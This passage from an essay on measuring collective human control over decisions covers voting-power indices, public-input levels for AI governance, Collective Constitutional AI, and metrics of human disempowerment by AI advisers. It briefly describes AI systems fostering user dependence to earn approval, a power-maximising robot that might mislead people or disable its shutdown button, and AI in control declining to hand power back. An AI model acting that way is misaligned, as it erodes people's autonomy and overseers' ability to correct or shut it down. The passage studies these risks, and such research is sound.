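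Making decisions easy to challenge can also favour people who are better organised. A developer with lawyers can contest every street closure while a night-shift worker contests none, and White's essay treats oligarchy as a danger that any serious democrat has to address. Suppose the 100 errors in the worked example fall equally on two neighbourhoods. Residents of the richer one appeal 15 of their 50 errors and win 9 reversals, while residents of the poorer one appeal 5 and win 1. The overall reversal rate is still 50 percent, but the city has corrected 18 percent of errors in the richer neighbourhood and 2 percent in the poorer one. An audit would reveal this gap only if it broke errors down by group.

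Organisation can help weaker groups as well. Appeals Centre Europe attributes its busiest month partly to user groups, and its hate speech disputes include cases about attacks on Roma people and migrants, many of whom might never have filed alone. Letting an association bring one challenge for everyone affected reduces the advantage of having time and money, and makes a faulty rule easier to challenge. If 60 of the city's 100 errors came from its outdated disability register, one successful challenge could lead the city to update the register and recheck every refusal. That would correct 60 errors but count as only one reversal in the appeal statistics.

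## Group agency: forming a joint decision and acting on it

If residents successfully challenge the city's outdated disability register, somebody still has to decide what replaces it. Some residents want doctors to decide who gets a permit, others want people to certify themselves, and others want fewer permits altogether. The city has to turn these views into one rule and then apply it. This requires group agency, a collective's ability to form coherent judgments and goals and act on them.

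The philosopher Christian List, working with Pettit, developed the best-known account of group agency. It starts from conditions that apply to any agent, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a company. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three:

- The agent has beliefs, or states that represent how things are.
- It has goals, or states that represent how it would like things to be.
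- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A city can have beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them. Its records show that ambulances take nine minutes, its adopted plan sets a target of seven, and its roads department can reopen a street. If the department ignored the plan, the city would still have beliefs and goals but could not act on them.

List argues that group agents are real because social scientists need them in their explanations. Economists explain a firm's prices by what the firm is trying to achieve, and scholars of international relations treat states the same way. But the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, since each villager still decides individually. Residents can therefore share an opinion, and even march for it together, without being able to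 decide anything as a group. Pettit (2023) adds requirements about how members relate to the group. For instance, they must acquiesce in what it does and authorise a voice to speak for it, and the group must be able to make commitments.

### Three consistent members, one inconsistent committee

Suppose a committee of three is judging whether the city should build a tram line. All three agree that the city should build it only if it is both affordable and needed.

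| | Affordable? | Needed? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. By two votes to one, the committee holds that the line is affordable, that it is needed, and that the city should not build it.

Legal scholars found this problem in courts where several judges decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. The committee rejects the tram if it votes only on the conclusion, but approves it if it votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion from the results.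 It could also keep the rejection and declare the tram unneeded, though most members think it is needed.

The procedures can give opposite results even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They all think the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all of them oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each premise, so a vote on the premises would impose a sacrifice that nobody wants.

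A language model could match the committee's opinions perfectly, answering yes to the three questions 67, 67 and 33 percent of the time, with a total variation distance of 0 from the members on each. Its answers would still not show whether the city is getting a tram, because that depends on the committee's procedure. A survey of the premises alone would show even less, because 67 percent on each also fits a committee in which two members say yes to both and the third says no to both. That committee has a majority for building.

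List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments while meeting three modest conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat members equally, and settle each question by the members' votes on that question alone, in the same way for every question. Voting on the premises breaks the last condition, because the committee never counts votes on whether to build. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its own majority on a question, which would lower its congruence score if congruence is measured question by question.

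The same thing can happen over months. In List and Pettit's example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, its earlier decisions limit how it can vote without contradicting itself. Steering a society involves a long series of such decisions. Even an accurate record of public opinion on each one doesn't show whether anybody is keeping the decisions compatible.

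If each of three members were equally likely to say yes or no to each premise, independently of everything else, the dilemma would arise about 9 percent of the time. In a large group of such people, it would arise about 25 percent of the time. Real opinions have more structure, which can make the dilemma less likely. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority judgments are consistent when the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The tram committee can't be lined up this way, because Member 1 would have to stand at one end for the vote on building and in the middle for the votes on the premises.

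Members can also vote strategically. Member 2 thinks the tram is affordable but unneeded. If the committee votes on the premises, she can block the tram by voting that it is unaffordable, and the minutes will then record a judgment that two of the three members think is false. This weakens the case for treating the committee as a single mind, because predicting its decision requires knowing what each member is trying to achieve. A group's official reasons, even when consistent, are therefore poor evidence of what its members believe.

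### Counting who can decide

Some groups never get as far as contradicting themselves, because their rules make it too hard to decide anything. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of this. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, counted every possible pattern of votes and asked how many lead to action. With n voters who can each vote for or against, there are 2ⁿ patterns. If W of them produce action, the group's power to act is

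A = W / 2ⁿ

Three voters can vote yes or no in 2³ = 8 ways. Under majority rule, four of these produce action (all three in favour, or exactly two), so A is 4/8, or 0.5.

If an automated system gets a veto, a proposal needs both a majority of the voters and the system's approval. The same four combinations of human votes now succeed only when the system also votes yes, so 4 of the 16 possible patterns lead to action and A falls to 0.25. If the system alone decides, action follows in the eight patterns where it votes yes, however the people vote, and A returns to 8/16, or 0.5.

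This index rates a group in which people have lost all say as highly as one in which they decide everything. It correctly shows that the group can act as readily as before, but it doesn't show whose votes matter. Researchers can measure that with Banzhaf power, which is named after John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose found it first, in 1946. A member's Banzhaf power is the share of the other members' vote patterns in which that member's vote decides the result.

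Under majority rule with three voters, a voter changes the outcome only when the other two split, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. If the system can veto the result, a voter changes the outcome only when the other two split and the system approves, which happens in two of eight combinations. If the system decides alone, a voter never changes the outcome.

| Rule | Group's power to act | Each voter's power | System's power |
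|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three voters | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Majority, with a system veto | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| System alone decides | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The two measures work only when used together. Power to act falls under the veto but not under the takeover, and the voters' Banzhaf power can fall to zero while the group goes on acting. Comparisons of Banzhaf power must also account for group size. In a city of 10,001 voters under majority rule, each voter has a Banzhaf power of only about 0.008, because a single vote rarely decides the outcome. Equal voting power gives that figure in a group that large, so a figure well below it would be the cause for concern.

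Coleman's paper split individual power into the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) defends the distinction against scholars who thought the Banzhaf measure made it redundant. Power to prevent is the share of successful voting patterns that a member could stop by switching to no. Power to initiate is the share of failed patterns that the member could rescue by switching to yes. Under plain majority rule, both are 0.5 for each of the three voters. The system's veto leaves their power to prevent at 0.5 but cuts their power to initiate to 2/12, or about 0.17. The power to initiate matters more than the power to prevent when a society needs to correct a mistake, because correcting it means changing what already exists.

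The same trade-off exists at the International Monetary Fund. Its most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. Leech calculates that this threshold gives the United States complete power to prevent action but, like every other member, almost no power to initiate it. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, warned in 1943 that a high threshold would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it would increase American power to stop them.

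More power to act is not always better. If any one of three farmers can decide to pollute a shared stream, seven of the eight patterns lead to pollution and A is 0.875. Stopping the pollution would probably take a majority, so the group can pollute more easily than it can agree to stop.

These indices treat every pattern of votes as equally likely, because they describe people's rights under the rules, not their habits. Leech calculates that the EU's Council of Ministers had a power to act of about 0.02 under the Nice treaty's rules for 27 members. Yet the Council regularly passes laws, because governments negotiate until most of them agree. Coleman accepted that the rules alone don't predict behaviour. An automated system that vetoed one proposal in a hundred would get the same score as one that vetoed half. This is partly an advantage when measuring steering capacity, because a rarely used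 veto can still block an important decision.

A more serious weakness is that the indices count only votes. A system that drafted every proposal and never voted would have no power in the table above, even if no proposal could reach the voters without it. Detecting that kind of power requires a model of the whole decision process.

### Six levels of public authority over AI

AI companies sometimes ask the public for advice, though they do not usually publish voting rules. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose a scale for judging how much authority such an exercise carries. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. On their scale, control passes from a company, regulator or other "unilateral authority" to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly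 of randomly chosen citizens.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which interprets the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a usable decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision that the company cannot veto if it is feasible |
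| L4 | Starts automatically under stated conditions, and its result is binding |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run |

At L1, for example, an assembly recommends rules about how far a chatbot may go in persuading people, but the company writes its own. At L3, the assembly's rules go into force. At L4, a new assembly meets whenever a stated condition arises, such as the planned deployment of a new model, whether or not the company wants one. At L5, the public process also controls what triggers an assembly.

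The lower levels correspond roughly to the rows of the voting table. At L1 the company alone decides, so participants have no formal power, however carefully it listens. L2 resembles majority rule with a veto, although the company must use its veto in a way it has announced beforehand. At L3 the company has no veto. The voting indices cannot distinguish L3 from L4, because they assume that a vote is taking place. The scale's distinction is useful because a binding vote would give participants little power if the company could decline to hold one.

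A level applies to one type of decision, so one organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but its broader policy opinions are advisory, at L1. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at L1, although they aim to represent the public and the board was not designed to. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, asking, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders are watching. They warn that moving a poor process up the scale could bind everyone to a bad decision.

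The scale ranks how much authority the public has over a decision but doesn't measure how important the decision is. A company could reach L5 on its chatbot's tone of voice while staying at L0 on whether to release the model. Ovadya and colleagues deliberately leave open which decisions the public should make, though they see a stronger case where a decision affects outsiders, people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large. The word "feasible" in L3 is also a concern, because a company that judges feasibility itself keeps something close to a veto.

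### Collective Constitutional AI

The public consultation from which Anthropic adopted only one principle is a good test of the scale because the researchers documented each step. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults helped write such a list. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

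Participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, the opinion-mapping tool that OvertonBench adapted, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. Polis then divided the voters into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, and the researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

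GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The least popular statement to make the list scored about 0.72. Multiplying the two groups' shares of agreement protects the smaller group. If 98 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.69 and miss the list, despite 88 percent support overall. A statement with 86 percent support in each group would score 0.74 and make it. No statement could pass unless about 72 percent of each group agreed, which is stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A minority spread across the two groups would not have had this protection.

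The researchers made many choices of their own in turning the votes into a model. They wrote 21 opening statements and rejected proposals such as having the AI report illegal activity, because a change to the principles could not make the model do that. They set the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing list. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Huang and colleagues are open about these choices, and most look reasonable, but participants had no say in them.

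The exercise also encountered a version of the discursive dilemma. Participants approved each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts between them. Under the final list, the model should choose the response that is "most friendly" and also the one that is as unbiased and objective as possible. When a user shows the model a bad business plan, those principles may favor different responses, and participants had not voted on which should take priority.

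The researchers trained one model on the public list and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's list. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories. On OpinionQA, however, the public model's answers were less representative of US political opinion, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give political opinions, and the public list heavily emphasized impartiality.

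A pluralism score fell when the public had more input. The participants had apparently asked for a model that doesn't express political views, and the answers of such a model look less like those of survey respondents. This is a single comparison between two models that are now old, and the drop was small. Still, it is a real case in which following a group's joint instructions conflicted with imitating its members' opinions, and someone who saw only the OpinionQA scores would have guessed wrong about which model the public had helped to shape.

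Ovadya and colleagues call the experiment a move from L0 to L1 because it informed development but did not bind Anthropic. They add that it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the results, and L3 with a binding commitment to adopt them. Neither change would have altered the public's list, so no test of the trained model could have revealed the experiment's level. A binding commitment would also have required a check on whether the model followed its principles, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this.

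### Whether a society has a will to measure

All this assumes that a large group can have a direction of its own. Many people doubt it, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, gives them good reasons. Suppose residents divide into three equal groups, which rank the plans for car-free streets as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
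| A | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access |
| B | Exemptions | Current access | Broad expansion |
| C | Current access | Broad expansion | Exemptions |

Two thirds of residents prefer broad expansion to exemptions, two thirds prefer exemptions to current access, and two thirds prefer current access to broad expansion. Whichever plan the city chooses, two thirds of residents would prefer another one. If the city holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining plan, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome without voting.

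Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, his theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a single social ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
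- It ranks x above y if everyone does.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

An objector can conclude that "what the city wants" is a product of the voting rule, so no metric can measure whether the city gets what it wants.

The conclusion is too strong, partly because cycles need an unusual pattern of opinion. Group C prefers both extremes to the compromise between them. If every resident had a favourite point on the line from broad expansion to current access, and liked plans less the further they were from that point, no cycle could arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that cycles should be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but that even small, systematic departures from this can make them much rarer. Limited experimental evidence also fits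 the idea that discussion before a vote leads people to place the options along one shared line.

A group can act without a single will behind its decisions. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies contain deep conflicts that no argument will remove, and hold together because they have ways of resolving disputes. They reject the view that people in a society share some hidden objective and disagree only through misunderstanding. List similarly allows for lasting power struggles inside a group agent, as long as treating the group as an agent still helps to explain what it does. A city that adopts exemptions by an agreed procedure has made a decision, even if most residents ranked another plan first, and anyone can check whether the streets then change.

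On this view, a researcher only needs to establish whether residents have a procedure that reaches decisions, whether each of them has some power within it, whether the losers accept its results, and whether residents can jointly change it. The researcher doesn't need to discover the city's true will. The answers will depend on the rule, as the objector says, but people can know the rule and argue about it. Arrow's theorem means that every rule has some defect, but it doesn't follow that all rules are equally bad, or that a city with a defective rule is no better off than a city with none.

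The reply is much weaker for humanity as a whole, which has no such standing procedure. Chin and colleagues list failing to "come together" to choose goals as one way a group can lack control. By List's standard, humanity looks more like the pedestrians on the street than a state, except where governments create a narrower arrangement, such as a treaty on a particular chemical.

A group can succeed as an agent without its members being in charge. If a city handed every decision to one automated system, its residents' votes would no longer count, but its decisions might well become more coherent. The city could avoid both the tram committee's contradiction and the cycle over car-free streets. It would have consistent goals, act on them promptly, and meet all of List's conditions for being an agent.

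## Measures of remaining human power

Researchers calculate voting-power indices from written rules, so the indices don't change when people lose power under the same rules. For example, residents could keep all their votes but increasingly cast them as an AI adviser recommends. To detect this, some researchers work out formally what a person could still bring about by trying. Others track social indicators, such as labour's share of income, that may show whether people's influence is declining.

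### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. People are free to ignore the advice but can still come to depend on it. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

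Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Oberman defines the value the person can guarantee as

W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u^{π,σ}(x, ε)

Here x is the person's situation, u is a goal that gives each outcome a value, π is the person's plan, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, and V is the resulting value. The person picks the best plan, assuming the adviser will send the worst possible messages. A person's power is the value they can guarantee in this way for every possible goal.

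Suppose someone chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. An adviser recommends the easy one, and she follows its advice 30 percent of the time. Her guarantee is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the adviser recommended the hard task instead, she would get 1, but her guarantee would still be 0.7, because nothing prevents the adviser from changing its recommendation. Oberman bases this measure on Pettit's idea of non-domination.

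Reliance can grow with use. In the model, it changes from one round to the next by

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ε rises from 0.3 to 0.37, and the guarantee falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

Oberman's main result about reliance is that relying more on an adviser never raises the guarantee, whatever the person's goal. The proof needs two assumptions. The first, called Echo, is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, with the same result. Such an adviser never has to help, so extra reliance only gives it more ways to do harm. The second is that people who don't follow the advice act as if they hadn't read it. This excludes a driver who sees a recommended detour, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Oberman leaves open whether the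 guarantee falls steadily for people who use advice this way.

He also shows that an adviser rewarded for users' approval can have an incentive to build reliance if users who rely on it more also approve of it more. In one example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in each later round, with every round worth 5 percent less than the one before. The later gains total 0.097 over fourteen rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and 0.102 over fifteen, which is more. The best strategy therefore never includes such a message in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round one, although approval is the reward in both.

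A language model's message can make a person more reliant on the model even when it recommends what they would have done anyway. Most pluralism benchmarks score each answer separately, so they could miss this effect. Measuring reliance only once, at launch, wouldn't solve the problem either, because later conversations change how much people rely on the model.

### Four requirements and three other measures

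Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

- It doesn't depend on assumptions about which goals are likely.
- It measures the ability to make outcomes different, rather than how good they happen to be.
- It is zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and equals the power of an agent acting directly when the person follows every message.
- It gives a single figure for how much less the person can now attain than at the start.

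He needs two measures to meet all four requirements, because the third concerns the adviser's power and the fourth concerns the person's own. He measures the adviser's power as the furthest its messages could move events from the person's default course. The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because someone who wants the sun to rise has a guarantee of 1 but no control over whether it does. Her lack of control shows up only if the measure also covers the opposite goal, for which her guarantee is 0.

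Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER as the average value an agent could achieve across a distribution of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

R is a goal drawn from the distribution, V*_R(s) is the best value the agent can achieve for that goal from situation s, and γ is the weight on the future. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for already being in s.

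Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens next. Channel capacity here is the most information, in bits, that the choice of action could carry about the outcome. A person who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead count the goals a person can reach:

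W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g when trying to. Setting ζ to 2 favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The table applies all four measures to the choice between the hard task and the easy task when an adviser always recommends the easy task. For POWER, each task's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

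| Measure | Never follows advice | Follows 30% of the time | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberman's guarantee for the hard task | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |

POWER is still 0.50 when the person has no control, because the one remaining outcome is worth 0.50 on average. It therefore counts luck as power, which violates the second requirement. POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in a dead end, the dead end has maximal POWER, but they prove that, in their example, a situation with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer under most distributions.

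Empowerment doesn't depend on anyone's goals, so it can't show whether a loss matters to the person. Someone who preferred the easy task all along would lose just as many bits by following the advice. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, also objects that someone holding a remote control for the whole universe has little real power without knowing what each button does. Heitzig and Potham reduce this problem by modelling people's limited information and judgment, so that unlabelled buttons add little to measured power. But neither their metric nor empowerment accounts for the importance of the options. Residents have 6.6 bits if they can choose any of 100 colours for the bollards, but only 1 bit if they can just open or close the street.

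Heitzig and Potham intend their metric as an objective for AI systems, whereas Oberman studies how an adviser with some other objective erodes people's power. In a small simulation, a robot trained on Heitzig and Potham's metric learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But their analysis suggests that such a robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour, or disable a button that would destroy it, if this increased total human power.

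### From one person to a city

Oberman describes his guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic", and the difference matters in an election. Suppose 60 percent of residents want to close a street, 40 percent want it open, and everyone follows the same adviser's recommendation 30 percent of the time. If the adviser recommends keeping the street open, the closure gets only 42 percent of the vote (0.6 × 0.7) and loses. Each supporter of the closure can still guarantee a 70 percent chance of voting for it, but together they can no longer win. In a large electorate, the majority starts to lose once reliance passes one sixth, so a gradual increase in individual reliance can suddenly remove the majority's ability to win.

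Increasing one person's power can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for the rest of the team to work. In the paper's simulations, an assistant trained to increase a user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The harm depended on the assistant's objective as well as the environment's layout, so it is partly avoidable.

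Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that penalises inequality. Apart from an adjustment for time, each person contributes −1/X, where X is the effective number of goals that person can reach. If someone goes from two options to one, their contribution falls from −½ to −1. No other single person who already has two options can make up for this, because their contribution can rise by less than ½. This protects individuals, but it doesn't measure joint decisions. A city could still score well if residents had full control over their own homes and none over their streets.

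Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure the group itself through its decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle a decision if they agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. When three residents decide by majority, any two form a minimal coalition. If an automated system has a veto, every minimal coalition also includes the system. If the system decides alone, it is the only minimal coalition. The formal model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

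These metrics would detect an automated veto or takeover, but they would still count two residents who vote as an adviser recommends as a human coalition. Moon and Boudreaux recognise the related danger that an AI may control which options reach people. A complete measure for a city would need to cover its formal coalitions, its members' reliance on advice and the source of its options. Nobody has yet combined all three.

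### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Formal measures need a model of what people could do, which is hard to build for a whole country. Social indicators are easier to collect, and two hypothetical cities can help test them.

In the rubber-stamp city, residents vote and councillors debate, but neither changes the outcome because the council adopts whatever its planning system recommends. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar future, in which elections continue but representatives ratify algorithmic recommendations.

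In the recall city, residents have handed street planning to an AI system and hardly anyone attends meetings. But a petition can force a binding vote on the arrangement, and every year city staff practise running the streets without the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

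A good indicator of lost influence should look worse in the rubber-stamp city than in the recall city. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as well as labour's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it.

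| Indicator | Rubber-stamp city | Recall city |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Can stay high if employers pay people to approve AI output | Can fall while residents keep control |
| Share of decisions AI mainly makes | Looks low if councillors' signatures count as decisions | High |
| Share of popular content AI creates | Can be low if people present material that AI selected | Can be high if residents choose and commission it |
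| Complexity of legislation | Can be low even if nobody can change the law | Can be high even if residents can repeal it |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Low, if researchers test whether votes change anything | High, if researchers test the power of recall |

Only the last indicator reliably distinguishes the cities, and it is the hardest to measure. Turnout would be a poor substitute because the rubber-stamp city would score better on it. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the general problem and list as an open question how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement of human influence.

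The other indicators are still useful as measures of risk. If institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, a falling labour share means people have less to bargain with, even if they haven't yet lost any decision. In the recall city, a falling share would be a reason to check whether the right of recall still works, and whether anyone could enforce it against a government that no longer needed residents' labour or taxes.

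Later projects face the same difficulty. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. But more AI influence can mean more or less human influence, depending on how people use it. According to the forum post on measuring disempowerment, people would not necessarily be disempowered even if everyone used AI to write all their code. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and testing whether people can predict how a system will behave.

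RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, recommends watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI's authority covers. Override rates are ambiguous for the same reasons as appeal statistics. Decision time is more informative about the rubber-stamp city, because a councillor who approves a 40-page plan in 20 seconds can't have read it. None of the three measures shows whether the recall city could take back control. Boudreaux says the researchers are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

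Some researchers measure resilience instead. Gandhi and colleagues introduced the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework in 2025, with Australia as the test case. It uses indicators of a society's vulnerability to AI risks, its ability to cope with a shock, and its ability to adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and applies it to Microsoft's public documents. Tools that let users detect failures and change how an agent operates would count in a company's favour, and the recall city would need such tools. But a society could recover quickly from every failure under a system that its members had no power to replace. Public documents also describe what a company offers without showing what its customers manage to do.

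*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound measure of different actors' power to shape AI. It models the measure on indices of democracy and human development, partly because those indices have changed policy debates. Such an index could show that a few companies were gaining power over everyone else. But a measure of disparity alone would be zero if everyone in a society were equally powerless.

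*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed real AI conversations on a large scale and found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, for reasons that remain uncertain. The study is the closest empirical counterpart to Oberman's ε, but it does not measure joint decisions, and a record of a conversation can't show whether the user could have managed without help.

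### Missing baselines, gaming and slow losses

Even a perfect measure of influence today wouldn't show whether people had lost any, because nobody knows how much they had before. Kulveit and colleagues note that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. For example, decades of data have not settled the dispute between Gilens and Enns over how much influence ordinary Americans had at the end of the twentieth century.

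Comparisons over time are harder when there are few decisions to compare. Suppose a city's decisions followed changes in opinion 12 times out of 20 before it adopted an AI planner and 9 times out of 20 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this drop from 60 to 45 percent, in either direction, more than 40 percent of the time.

The baseline can also move. Oberman compares people with what they could originally achieve alone, but unused skills fade. Suppose the driver's unaided performance falls from 1 to 0.6 while she follows advice 30 percent of the time. Her guarantee is now 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is 0.58 below her original ability but only 0.18 below what she could do alone today. A city that measured its loss only against what its current staff could do alone could similarly overlook most of it.

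Researchers can partly avoid this problem by recording results before institutions delegate more to AI, and by comparing institutions that adopt AI at different times. Some tests are useful even without earlier results, such as checking whether a city can run its traffic signals for a week without the AI system.

Once governments or companies have to meet a target for human influence, they can raise the measured figure without giving people more influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, but an agency could comply by hiring people to sign whatever the system produces. If the target were the time people take to decide, the agency could disable the "approve" button for a minute. If it were the number of decisions people override, staff could reverse a few trivial ones each week.

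Planted errors are harder to game. The forum post suggests sending overseers cases they should flag and seeing whether they do. A tester could insert a crossing time too short for a wheelchair user, and stop it from taking effect if staff approved it. The cases must be secret and keep changing, or staff will learn to recognise them. A reader's comment on the post points out that this method can still miss failures caused by an institution's incentives, such as when staff notice a problem but do nothing because they fear liability.

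Slow losses are hard to detect even when nobody is gaming the measure. Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment of loss, because each decision to delegate can make sense and feel like a relief. According to the paper on policy myopia, visible crises also keep drawing governments' attention away from slow erosion. Statistical uncertainty delays detection further. Suppose a measure of influence falls by 2 points a year, and each annual estimate has a margin of error of 6 points. The margin for the difference between two estimates is about 8.5 points, so a simple comparison with the first year would take five years to show a clear decline.

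Five years may be too long, because the ability to recover can disappear by then. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss might become permanent: the AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems might cost too much. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise this requires. A yearly recall exercise would reveal a failure immediately, with no need to wait for a trend.

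### A field test for one institution

The design proposed below would test whether residents influence a city department that uses an AI planner to set crossing times at traffic lights. It builds on Enns's recommendation of experiments that vary the requests officials receive, and on the forum post's idea of planting cases that overseers should catch. All figures are invented.

An independent team finds 200 crossings where some residents want more time for pedestrians, others want less, and either choice would be safe. The team tosses a coin for each crossing to decide which side gets help filing a request. Every request is genuine, but chance determines which side the department hears from more.

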